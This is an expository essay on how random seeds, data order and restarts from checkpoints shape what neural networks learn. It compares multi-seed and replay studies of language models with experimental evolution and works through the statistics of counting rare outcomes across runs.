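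In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. Several solutions may do equally well on the training data and an ordinary test, and chance then determines which one a run finds.

In a newer example, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. For a simple statement, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one, but the two rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that can fly does sing". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn that can fly sing?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Can my unicorn that fly does sing?". The question examples in training fitted both rules, and the researchers varied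 how strongly the other training sentences favoured the main-auxiliary rule.

When 90% of those sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the new sentences, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer networks applied a rule more consistently but differed more from one another, because they did not all learn the same rule. Their average score would describe almost none of them. Even when all of the other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, networks from some seeds still learned the wrong one.

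### Skills that only some seeds acquire

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. One explanation is that a network can learn such a skill only above a certain size. Another is that the jump comes from the scoring, as when a test gives no credit for an almost correct answer. Zhao and colleagues propose that, at a given size, only some seeds produce a network that learns the skill. The share of seeds that do may rise gradually with size, even when a single run at each size shows a jump.

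In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two separate groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while average accuracy and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The split between the groups appeared suddenly. No network succeeded below a minimum size, but just above it some runs already did very well. In this experiment, a network had to be large enough to learn the skill, and whether it then did so depended on the seed.

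Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of seeds produce networks that learn a skill at three increasing network sizes. A researcher who trains one network per size would have a 20% chance of seeing a smaller network learn the skill and a larger one fail. A sudden rise or fall across single runs may therefore reflect only which seeds the researcher used.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured errors on a continuous scale, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They also found two groups in a larger language model, Qwen2.5, on a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU. To avoid training from scratch, they replaced the model's final attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news and test-style questions.

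When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or better. A model three times the size succeeded in every run at 10%. The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so it did not show that the runs differed in kind.

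The skill that separates these two groups is quite basic, because a model can reach 25% just by answering in the right format. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment is more informative about whether a damaged model recovers a skill than about whether a new model would acquire one.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar differences in the ten Pythia seeds at each size. In one task, a network had to continue a repeated sequence by copying the number that had come next the first time. All ten networks could do this by the end of training at 160 million and 410 million weights, but at smaller sizes some never could. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Each task used a single prompt, although the researchers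 report that the results hold with several.

The networks that succeeded did so at very different points in training, so a run that has not acquired a skill may have needed more time. If every run eventually acquires the skill, but abruptly and at a random moment, stopping them all at the same step will still produce one group with the skill and one without. Evolutionary replays of fixed length have the same problem. This explanation fits the addition results less well, because Zhao and colleagues trained those networks until they had learned the training data. But some networks begin to generalise only long after that point.

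Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden improvement to attention heads, the components that determine how much each token's processing draws on each earlier token. For each task, they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The experiment resembles Leon and colleagues' insertion of an active *citT* gene into bacteria that could not yet use citrate. It helps explain actualization, the change that produced the skill, but not why that change was more likely or came earlier in some seeds.

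### The same algorithm with different components

Two networks that do the same task equally well may do it in different ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) examined this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using a task whose mathematics they understood completely. In one version, the network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

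Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks solve this task with matrices, which are grids of numbers. A network turns the two rearrangements into matrices, multiplies them, and finds the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation. There are six basic representations for five objects, not counting a trivial one that carries no information. A network can use any of them or combine several.

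Across 50 seeds, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most commonly a network learned two, usually the simplest representation and a system of 4 × 4 matrices. The simplest representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Other runs used larger matrices or more than two representations, but none used the largest representation. Networks generally learned the simplest one first, but the order otherwise varied.

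The researchers distinguish two claims about universality. Strong universality means that similar training produces the same components in every network. Weak universality means that all the networks follow the same principles but may use different components. The variation across the 50 seeds is evidence against the strong claim. The researchers found evidence for the weak claim in 56 further networks, four seeds for each combination of seven versions of the task and two network designs. Similarly, the twelve *E. coli* populations repeatedly mutated the same genes through different DNA changes.

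Chughtai and colleagues could count the networks that shared a component because they had a complete list of possible components from mathematics. Biologists have a comparable list in the ancestor's genome. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a researcher has to decide which parts of two networks correspond before counting shared components.

### Why a gene is easier to match than a circuit

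All twelve populations inherited their genes from one ancestor. A gene keeps a recognisable sequence and usually its place on the chromosome, so biologists can confidently match *spoT* in one population to *spoT* in another. The units of two networks with different initial weights have no common origin, so a unit in one network has no more connection to the unit at the same position in the other than to any other unit in that layer.

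The numbering of units is also arbitrary. Suppose a network's output is 3a + 5b, where a and b are the values of two hidden units. Exchanging the units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of weights, but the output becomes 5b + 3a, which is the same function. A layer with ten units has 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orderings. Two networks that differ only in numbering could therefore look very different when their weights are compared directly.

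A circuit is a group of connected components that together perform a task inside a network. To decide whether two runs share a circuit, a researcher has to match components by what they do. Starting the runs from the same initial weights, with different data orders, would at least give the components a common origin, as in bacterial populations, though their roles could still change during training.

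Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched attention heads by their behaviour. They trained each of their smaller designs 50 times and a larger one, GPT-2 small, five times. They gave the networks from two runs the same prompts and recorded how strongly each head connected each token to every other. These patterns are comparable because they refer to the same tokens in both networks. For each head in the first network, the researchers found the most similar head in the same layer of the second. They averaged the similarity of the best match over all the other runs. A score of 1 means every other run had a head with the same pattern in that layer.

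In a network with eight layers, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least repeatable, especially in deeper networks. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the heads of deeper networks much more repeatable with almost no effect on how well the networks predicted text. So a small change in the training setup can affect how repeatable mechanisms are without changing how repeatable performance is.

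A best-match score needs a baseline, because the most similar of several candidates will look fairly similar even when none of them corresponds. Two heads in one run may also match the same head in another. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the first and last layers resemble one another more than heads within the middle layers do. Almost any candidate in the first and last layers may therefore be a good match, which could explain part of those layers' higher scores. In evolution experiments, the overlap of mutated genes between different environments provides such a baseline. For attention heads, a useful baseline would be the average similarity between a head and all the candidates in the other run.

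Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. It appeared more stable than the heads, which could help explain how networks with different heads produce similar outputs. But they measured it with a different statistic, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

Some components seem to form at similar times in different runs but in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports this for the Pythia networks' heads that attend to the previous token. In the smallest networks, these heads tended to appear in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed. A researcher who looked only in the third layer would conclude that some runs lacked them. By contrast, different seeds learned the repetition task at widely different times, possibly because it needs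 several heads to work together.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports strikingly similar large-scale structure in small language models trained from four different seeds. But the researchers studied only one of the models closely and did not determine why the others differed in detail.

Even matching individual units may be too strict. A network can represent a feature, such as whether a word is plural, as a pattern across many units, which is a direction in a space with one dimension for each unit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two seeds learn the same features but in different directions, and that a suitable rotation of the whole space aligns them. If so, the networks' activity would agree closely after rotation, even though their weights would seem to have little in common.

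More flexible matching also makes false matches easier to find. In a 512-dimensional space, a rotation can align any set of 100 mutually perpendicular directions with any other such set, even if the features have nothing in common. Researchers should therefore choose the rotation using some features and check whether it also aligns others.

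## Networks restarted from checkpoints or fine-tuned from different pretraining runs

Training from several seeds shows how much finished networks differ, but not when during training those differences became likely. Researchers can investigate the timing by restarting a run from several of its checkpoints, much as Blount and his colleagues restarted bacteria from frozen samples in the citrate replays. They can also fine-tune networks from different pretraining runs on one new task, as in the two-phase maltose experiment. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on networks, although the restart studies mostly measure something different from the citrate replays.

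### Copies with a shared early history

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a restart procedure called instability analysis. They train an image classifier for k steps, copy it, and train both copies to the end. Each copy is trained on the images in a different order and with different random changes to them, such as mirroring. Any difference between the final networks therefore comes from this randomness after step k.

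To compare the final networks, the researchers follow the straight line between their weights, W₁ and W₂. Each point on the line is a network with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. If E is the error rate, the barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends:

barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]/2

The formula also works with the loss in place of the error rate. Suppose a network has a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)². Networks with w = 1 and w = −1 both have a loss of zero, but the network halfway between them, with w = 0, has a loss of 1. The barrier between the two minima is therefore 1.

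Frankle and colleagues measured error at 30 points on each line and called a network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. Only their smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, was stable from the start. For the others, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. By error on test images, though, all of them became stable fairly early. ResNet-20, a small classifier of everyday photos, became stable after about 3% of training, and VGG-16 after 1.5%. Two networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection took 20% and 16% of training. By error on the training images, one of these two became stable later and the other was not stable at any point the researchers tested.

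Copies made late in training also have less time to drift apart, the same problem that affects evolutionary replays with a fixed end point. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies a full-length run, and found barriers indistinguishable from those before. Fort and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). They trained pairs of copies at a constant step size until the distance between them settled, and found that copies that separated later still ended up with more similar predictions. Fort and colleagues describe training as chaotic at first and stable later.

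Researchers still use the barrier partly because averaging the weights of two networks can produce a good network only if no high barrier lies between them. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of methods for combining networks, presents instability analysis for this reason.

### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies start out identical and are then exposed to different chance events, as in Gould's identical restart. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used an altered restart instead. They trained a network to step t, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on the same batches with the same random changes, so any divergence had to come from the changed weights. In Beatty's terms, this experiment tests causal dependence, whereas training copies on different data orders tests unpredictability.

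At the start of training, an alteration only 0.01% as large as the initial weights, or a change to a single weight, left a high barrier between the final ResNet-20 networks. The same alterations had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and beyond the halfway point, only very large alterations, about 10% of the initial scale, had any effect. Sensitivity therefore falls gradually, and the point at which copies become stable in Frankle and colleagues' experiment depends on how much ordinary training noise disturbs them.

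The copies might have diverged only in how their units were numbered, so Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink. A better matching method might still reduce them, but copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal activity, so they had probably learned different functions.

A gentler start to training, larger batches, and a wider, shallower network made the outcome more stable, but no setting tested removed the early sensitivity entirely. Weight decay made the outcome less stable, although Bali and colleagues found that it made attention heads more repeatable across seeds. The two studies used different kinds of network and measured different things, so the results need not conflict.

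### How much disagreement remains

A threshold on the barrier gives only a yes-or-no answer. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, instead measured how much two language models disagree after different amounts of shared training. They trained models of six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million weights, to predict text one byte at a time. (In English, a byte is usually one character.)

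Each parent run trained on 200 bytes of text per weight, with checkpoints at 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per weight. A branched run resumed from the saved weights and optimizer state, which holds running averages of past gradients and affects the next steps. It trained on the same remaining text as the parent, but in a different order. For comparison, an independent reference run at each size used different initial weights and a different data order from the beginning.

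They measured disagreement by pooling the predictions of two networks. For each possible next byte, they averaged the logarithms of the two probabilities, then rescaled the results to add up to one. The spread is the amount by which pooling lowers the loss:

spread = average loss of the two networks − loss of the pooled prediction

Pooling two identical networks doesn't lower their loss, so their spread is zero. In one test with 2.7 million weights, the parent and its latest branch had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte, and pooling lowered it to 1.535. An independent pair had the same average loss, but pooling lowered it to 1.512. The branched pair's spread was therefore only about a quarter of the independent pair's.

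The five larger sizes gave similar results at each branch point:

| Share of training in common | Disagreement retained, compared with independent runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% to 95% |
| 2.5% | 83% to 89% |
| 12.5% | 66% to 70% |
| 62.5% | 25% to 38% |

If b is the amount of shared training and T the total, the share of disagreement lost approximately follows a power law:

share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

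The exponent is close to one half, so making the shared part four times as long roughly doubles the loss. Two runs that separate halfway through would lose about 63% of the disagreement. (These coefficients come from tests on recent web text. The table uses text like that in training, for which the fitted law is nearly the same.)

The law can't hold at the end of training, where it predicts that 14% of the disagreement would remain even though the two networks are identical. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out the smallest size because its earliest branch disagreed with the parent slightly more than the independent run did, and a power law can't represent a negative loss of disagreement. The 20 values they fitted come from only five parent runs. At each size, all four values depend on the same reference run, so an unusual reference would shift them together. Late branches also had less training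 left to diverge. Checks at earlier end points suggested that the branch point and the total length of training matter separately, not only through their ratio.

The law predicts that 82% of the disagreement remains after 3% shared training, while ResNet-20 copies that separate at 3% already end up with no barrier between them. The networks and tasks differ, but both results could hold for the same network because, as Kwok and colleagues point out, two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers to individual examples. The point at which a run's outcome seems settled therefore depends on the measure.

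Fine-tuning methods that leave most of a network unchanged preserve even less variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also continued training from their latest checkpoint with LoRA, a common method that trains only small added matrices. Pairs of these networks disagreed two to four times less than pairs trained with all weights free to change.

### Distance and potentiation

The citrate replays measured how often restarts from each point reached a particular outcome, whereas these studies measure how far apart the final networks are. If a share p of the restarts from some checkpoint acquire a skill, the probability that only one of two restarts has it is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% whether p is 10% or 90%, so this disagreement could be the same before and after something in a run's history made the skill nine times as likely.

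Disagreement among restarts can rise as an outcome becomes more likely. In the citrate replays, the chance of success rose from almost zero to a few per cent, so restarts from late samples were more likely to differ than restarts from early ones. The distance between two networks also combines all their differences, including many unimportant ones. Distance sometimes tracks an important outcome, as when the BERT networks that relied on a shortcut lay in a different basin from those that used grammar, but only testing the outcome can establish that.

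A limited search for network studies that estimate the probability of a named outcome at each restart point found one close match. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains language models further from different checkpoints by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers, but here the rewards are random. The named outcome is a "jackpot", a rise in accuracy of more than ten percentage points by the end of this training. The study estimates the probability of a jackpot separately for each checkpoint, which is how a replay measures potentiation. Because the probe is an unusual kind of training, these estimates may differ from the chance that ordinary training would produce the same gain.

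Part of the study uses eight random-reward runs at each selected checkpoint, which is enough to detect only large changes. If none of the eight runs hits the jackpot, the true probability could be as high as about 37%. Even a rise from none of eight at one checkpoint to four of eight at another would be weak evidence, since a split this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The definition of success can also change how starting points rank. The study also uses an absolute threshold of 50% accuracy, which a checkpoint at 45% could reach with a small gain and a checkpoint at 5% could not. Measuring success by gain in accuracy instead limits checkpoints that start above 90%, since they can never gain more than ten points. In evolution experiments, final fitness and fitness gained can likewise rank the same starting points differently.

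*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines whether a model's tendency to disclose its failures is stable under reinforcement learning. To isolate one source of chance, the researchers restore the complete state of a parent run partway through training and change only the random sampling of the model's later answers, keeping the prompts in the same order. They also treat each training run as one observation, however many answers it produces. But they mostly report standard deviations across runs, which measure how much the behaviour varies, not how likely a particular outcome is from each restart point.

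A single replay can show that something is possible. In *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026), a network controls a grid of cells that should grow into a picture of a flower and stay that way. The researchers repeated one failed run and saved a checkpoint at step 1,053 of 8,000. With the saved network, 552 cells were still alive after 4,096 updates of the grid, whereas with the final network all the cells had died by update 47. The run had therefore produced a usable network, which further training made unusable. The researchers acknowledge that one replay can't show how often this happens. Many restarts from step 1,053, and from points before and after it, would show when failure became likely.

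*Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) uses restarts to look for a cause, a design Ferguson and Lalejini would call an engineered replay. The researchers copy one trained network into three branches. The first continues training with new examples added, the second with the same number of duplicates of old examples, and the third with no additions. Comparing the branches separates the effect of new information from the effect of a larger training set.

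### MultiBERTs as a nested experiment

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch 25 times, changing the initial weights and the data order each time. They then fine-tuned each network five times on each of several language tasks. The nested design is the same as in the maltose experiment, with 25 founders and five replicates each, so the variance formula used there can separate the effects of pretraining history from those of chance during fine-tuning.

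On test examples similar to the training data, two fine-tuned networks agreed on more than 90% of answers in all but one task. Agreement was only 1 to 2 percentage points lower when the networks came from different pretraining runs. For example, if networks from the same pretraining run disagreed on 8% of answers and networks from different runs disagreed on 9.5%, pretraining history would account for about a sixth of the 9.5%. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs was considerably larger on test sets built to differ from the training data.

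History also had a large effect on gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between a classifier's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation. Accuracy was similar across pretraining seeds, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range came from training the classifiers, but the researchers attribute a large part to the pretraining seed.

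The pattern resembles the maltose experiment, where fitness converged but cell size still reflected earlier history. Here, however, the researchers kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so the second phase could not remove differences left by pretraining. The bias result therefore shows that the pretrained networks differed, but not that the difference would survive full fine-tuning.

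Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training each of the 25 networks for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Because they compared each network with itself before and after this training, the wide variation between pretraining seeds did not obscure the effect. A researcher who compared one treated network with an unrelated untreated one could easily have found a higher correlation in the treated network.

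"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for calculating uncertainty. It draws 25 pretraining seeds at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and draws the test items in the same way. If there are several fine-tuning runs per seed, it averages them. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on the particular seeds and test items.

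The researchers also pretrained 25 more networks entirely on the swapped text. These networks averaged a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the networks that had received only the extra 50,000 steps. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the seeds, but 0.132 when they resampled both seeds and occupations, so the apparent advantage of full retraining could have come from the choice of occupations.

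MultiBERTs also includes intermediate checkpoints from five of the pretraining runs. Kwok and colleagues used such checkpoints to test whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more stable. They fine-tuned copies of checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, making small alterations during fine-tuning. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint produced the highest barriers. They found a similar pattern when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems, but the opposite in image classifiers. Since both copies in each comparison came from the same checkpoint, these barriers reflect how easily a small disturbance can redirect fine-tuning, not differences in pretraining history.

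### Crossing initial weights with data order

In a nested design, each pretrained network may be fine-tuned with different data orders, so the design can't show whether a particular order tends to be good or bad. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used a crossed design, which paired every weight seed with every data-order seed. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT on each of three tasks with all 625 combinations of 25 weight seeds and 25 data-order seeds. On a fourth, larger task they used 15 seeds of each kind, which brought the total across all four tasks to 2,100 runs. The weight seed set the initial weights of only the new final layer, which contains 0.0006% of the network's weights.

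For each task, they compared the standard deviation of performance over all runs with the average standard deviation when one of the seeds stayed fixed:

| Task | All runs | Weight seed fixed | Data-order seed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
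| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two seeds contribute about equally. But the table also shows that fixing either one removes little of the variation. For paraphrases, the variance with the weight seed fixed is about (0.058/0.061)², or 90%, of the total. The weight seed alone therefore explains at most about 10% of the variance, and the same calculation gives at most 6% for the data order. At least 84% remains. For the other three tasks, in the order of the table, the remainder is at least 86%, 68% and 73%. (These are lower limits because averaging standard deviations, instead of variances, understates the variation that remains.)

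Much of the remainder probably reflects particular combinations of seeds. A data order that works well with one set of initial weights may work badly with another, much as a mutation's effect can depend on other mutations (epistasis). However, each combination ran only once, so the design can't separate such interactions from other sources of chance, such as rounding differences. On the three smaller tasks, some runs also failed, scoring little better than always giving the most common answer. The standard deviation partly reflects how often this happened.

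The researchers also tested whether some seeds are better than others by comparing the best and worst seed of each kind. All eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level. But even if all the seeds were equally good, the gap between the best and worst of 25 would typically have a p-value of about 0.008, assuming 25 runs per seed and normally distributed scores. Only two of the eight results, the weight seed for paraphrases and the data order for reviews, would clearly remain significant after correcting for choosing the most extreme pair.

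Weight seed 12 provides better evidence that initial weights matter. It ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. If rankings on different tasks were unrelated, the chance of any of the 15 weight seeds used in all four tasks ranking in the top three every time would be about 0.5%.

The data from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues allow a rough version of the same calculation for pretraining. Pairs of runs with different initial weights but the same data order disagreed about 96% as much as fully independent runs. Pairs with the same initial weights that separated after 0.5% of training disagreed about 92% as much. If initial weights and data order contributed separately, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 188%. For small differences, the spread behaves like a variance, so the excess of about 88% comes from the interaction between the two. Changing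 either one near the start is enough to produce a run that differs from the original almost as much as an independent run does, as Kwok and colleagues' experiment with a single weight suggests. The exact figure is uncertain because there was only one parent run per size.

Measurement error can also look like an effect of the seed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates the two for networks that control a robot arm. When the researchers retested the same networks, 40 of 120 object placements had a different outcome. For one type of network, SmolVLA, four training seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts after training on 50 demonstrations. The variance among these counts is 8.25. If the attempts are independent, chance accounts for about 2.1 of this and the seed for the rest, about three quarters. With 200 demonstrations, the counts were 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the seed's share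 is about two thirds. Four seeds give only a rough estimate. The researchers identified a likely cause of the seed effect: the demonstrations began with an idle period, and some networks learned to wait, so the arm often never started. For another type of network, ACT, the seeds differed no more than repeated tests would explain.

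## Designing a multi-seed study with the lessons of experimental evolution

Researchers have used all three replay designs on neural networks, though usually with fewer controls than microbiologists use. The more training resembles evolution, the more of the biologists' method they can borrow. Training and evolution both involve chance, build each state on the one before, and have a history that researchers can save, so both can be replayed.

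### Explaining a network through its history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers should explain networks much as biologists explain organisms. Her field, interpretability, is the study of how networks work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, notes that most research in the field still treats a trained model as static. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra compares this to explaining an animal's traits without asking how they evolved. A structure in a finished network may look important but do nothing. It may be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect of training.

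She gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. When researchers stopped such units from forming during training, performance improved, which suggests that the network didn't need them.

Saphra and her colleagues trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the networks fell into clusters that behaved differently on unfamiliar data. The clusters might have been separate endpoints of training, or one might have been a stage that slower runs had not yet left. The researchers could not tell which from the finished networks, so they looked at earlier checkpoints. Networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster.

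Saphra also considers differences between seeds useful evidence. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across many runs that are otherwise alike, they are probably linked, which no single network could show. They may still have a common cause, and Saphra says causal claims require interventions. *Position* (2026) gives another reason to study training: an explanation of the process applies to every network it produces, not just to one set of weights.

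### Where the comparison breaks down

Saphra concedes that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Training has no competing population, and its steps, unlike mutations, are not blind. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) answers the second point by comparing training to selective breeding, where people control the variation but change still accumulates through selection. That may justify calling training a form of selection, but it doesn't show whether a result from experimental evolution will hold for a neural network.

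Some mathematical results bring the two processes closer. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses networks that learn through random changes to their weights. In one version of this procedure, the computer keeps every change that lowers the loss L, and keeps a change that raises it by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL). If the changes are small, with standard deviation σ, the average step is

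average step = −(βσ²/2) × ∇L

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. The computer rejects a few uphill changes and no downhill ones, so the changes it keeps point slightly downhill on average. The result holds for a single copy of the network, so the lack of a population is not a fundamental obstacle.

However, the equivalence holds for the average over many runs, while a replay measures how runs differ. If the slope is 1, σ is 0.01 and β is 2, the average step is 0.0001 and a typical random change is about 100 times as large. The steady downhill movement takes around 10,000 steps to match the typical accumulated random displacement. Ordinary gradient descent with the same average path could have far less scatter between runs.

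*Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a more general equation, which Frank derived for natural selection, gradient descent and several other processes:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is whatever changes, f is the force on it, M scales and directs that force, b is a bias and ξ is noise. The processes share this form but differ in what each term contains. A replay depends heavily on the noise, so we cannot use the shared form to predict the result of one process from the other.

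The most serious objection to the analogy is that history matters for different reasons in evolution and in training. In a flask, it matters partly because useful mutations are rare and new mutants usually die out, as in the citrate experiments. Gradient descent does not depend on rare mutations, because it calculates a change for all the weights at every step, so a skill that appears late or in only a few runs must have a different explanation. For networks, potentiation should therefore mean only a measured rise in the probability of an outcome, with no assumption about its cause.

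Only the statistical lessons survive this objection. One success in twelve trials gives the same confidence interval whether the trials are flasks or training runs. Researchers in both fields have to count independent histories, separate real differences from measurement error, and compare restarts from several points under the same conditions. Findings about diminishing returns or which traits converge depend on how organisms evolve. They can suggest hypotheses about networks, but those hypotheses need their own tests.

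### How many runs a rare outcome needs

Suppose one of 12 runs behaves in an unusual way. The best estimate of the probability is 1/12, or about 8%, but the 95% confidence interval is the same 0.2% to 38% as for growth on citrate in Lenski's twelve populations. At the lower limit, one or more cases in 12 runs would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^12 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.002

At the upper limit, one case or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

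(1 − p)^12 + 12p(1 − p)^11 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.38

If none of the 12 runs shows the behaviour, its probability could still be as high as 22%, because (1 − 0.22)^12 is about 0.05. This is a one-sided limit; the two-sided method used for one case in 12 would give 26%. With more runs, the one-sided limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so if none of 100 runs showed the behaviour, its probability could still be as high as about 3%.

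To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, the number of runs n must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Probability in each run | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | Chance of seeing it in 12 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 299 |

Seeing an outcome once takes far fewer runs than measuring how common it is. Estimating a probability of 10% to within about five percentage points takes roughly 140 runs. Comparing two recipes also takes many runs. If an outcome occurs in 10% of runs with one recipe and 30% with another, a study needs roughly 60 to 70 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

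### Two studies of pre-pretraining

Most network studies use far fewer seeds than this. Two 2026 studies of pre-pretraining show when that matters. In pre-pretraining, a language model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model with a billion weights could reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens this way, but that figure came from one run.

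Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested pre-pretraining with three seeds per setup. They trained their smallest networks in 48 setups, combining six natural languages, four artificial ones and two tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens). Pre-pretraining reduced the number of tokens needed with all three seeds in 20 setups and increased it with all three in 6. In the other 22, the direction of the effect differed between seeds or some of the effects were close to zero.

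If each result were a coin flip, all three seeds would agree in a quarter of the 48 setups, or about 12. They agreed in 26, mostly on a gain, so the method probably helps in some setups. One combination of tokenizer and artificial language gave a gain with every seed in all six natural languages. But agreement among three seeds in a single setup is weak evidence, because the true chance of a gain could be as low as 29%.

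The results for one of their largest networks, trained on English, are even less consistent. All four artificial languages saved 16% to 18% of the tokens with the first seed but required 17% to 22% more with the second. A researcher who used only the first seed would have seen four results that seemed to confirm one another. But all four were probably measured against the same ordinary training run, so if that run went badly, every alternative would look good.

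The measure can also exaggerate small differences. Loss usually falls slowly late in training, so a tiny difference in final loss can correspond to many tokens. If the ordinary run's loss fell by only 0.01 over the last fifth of training, a network that was 0.01 better throughout that period would appear to save about 20% of the tokens.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, used larger networks, with up to 7 billion weights, and much more text. They ran most settings once but repeated one setting, with 3 billion weights, using three seeds. The table gives the effect of pre-pretraining for each seed. The confidence intervals treat each seed as one observation and assume normally distributed effects:

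| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ten general tests, in points | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.5 to +2.1 |
| Score on a grammar test, in points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.3 to +1.8 |
| Loss on text that repeats an earlier list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.142 to +0.076 |

Three seeds were enough to establish the gain on the general tests, because it was large compared with the variation between seeds, but too few to show whether the other two measures had changed.

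The third measure matters because Yamaguchi and colleagues think pre-pretraining helps networks retrieve information from earlier in a text. They called an effect stable if its average over several late checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation across them. The retrieval effect was three times its standard deviation with the first seed but reversed with the second. Checkpoints from one run, like repeated fitness assays of one population, cannot show how much another run would differ.

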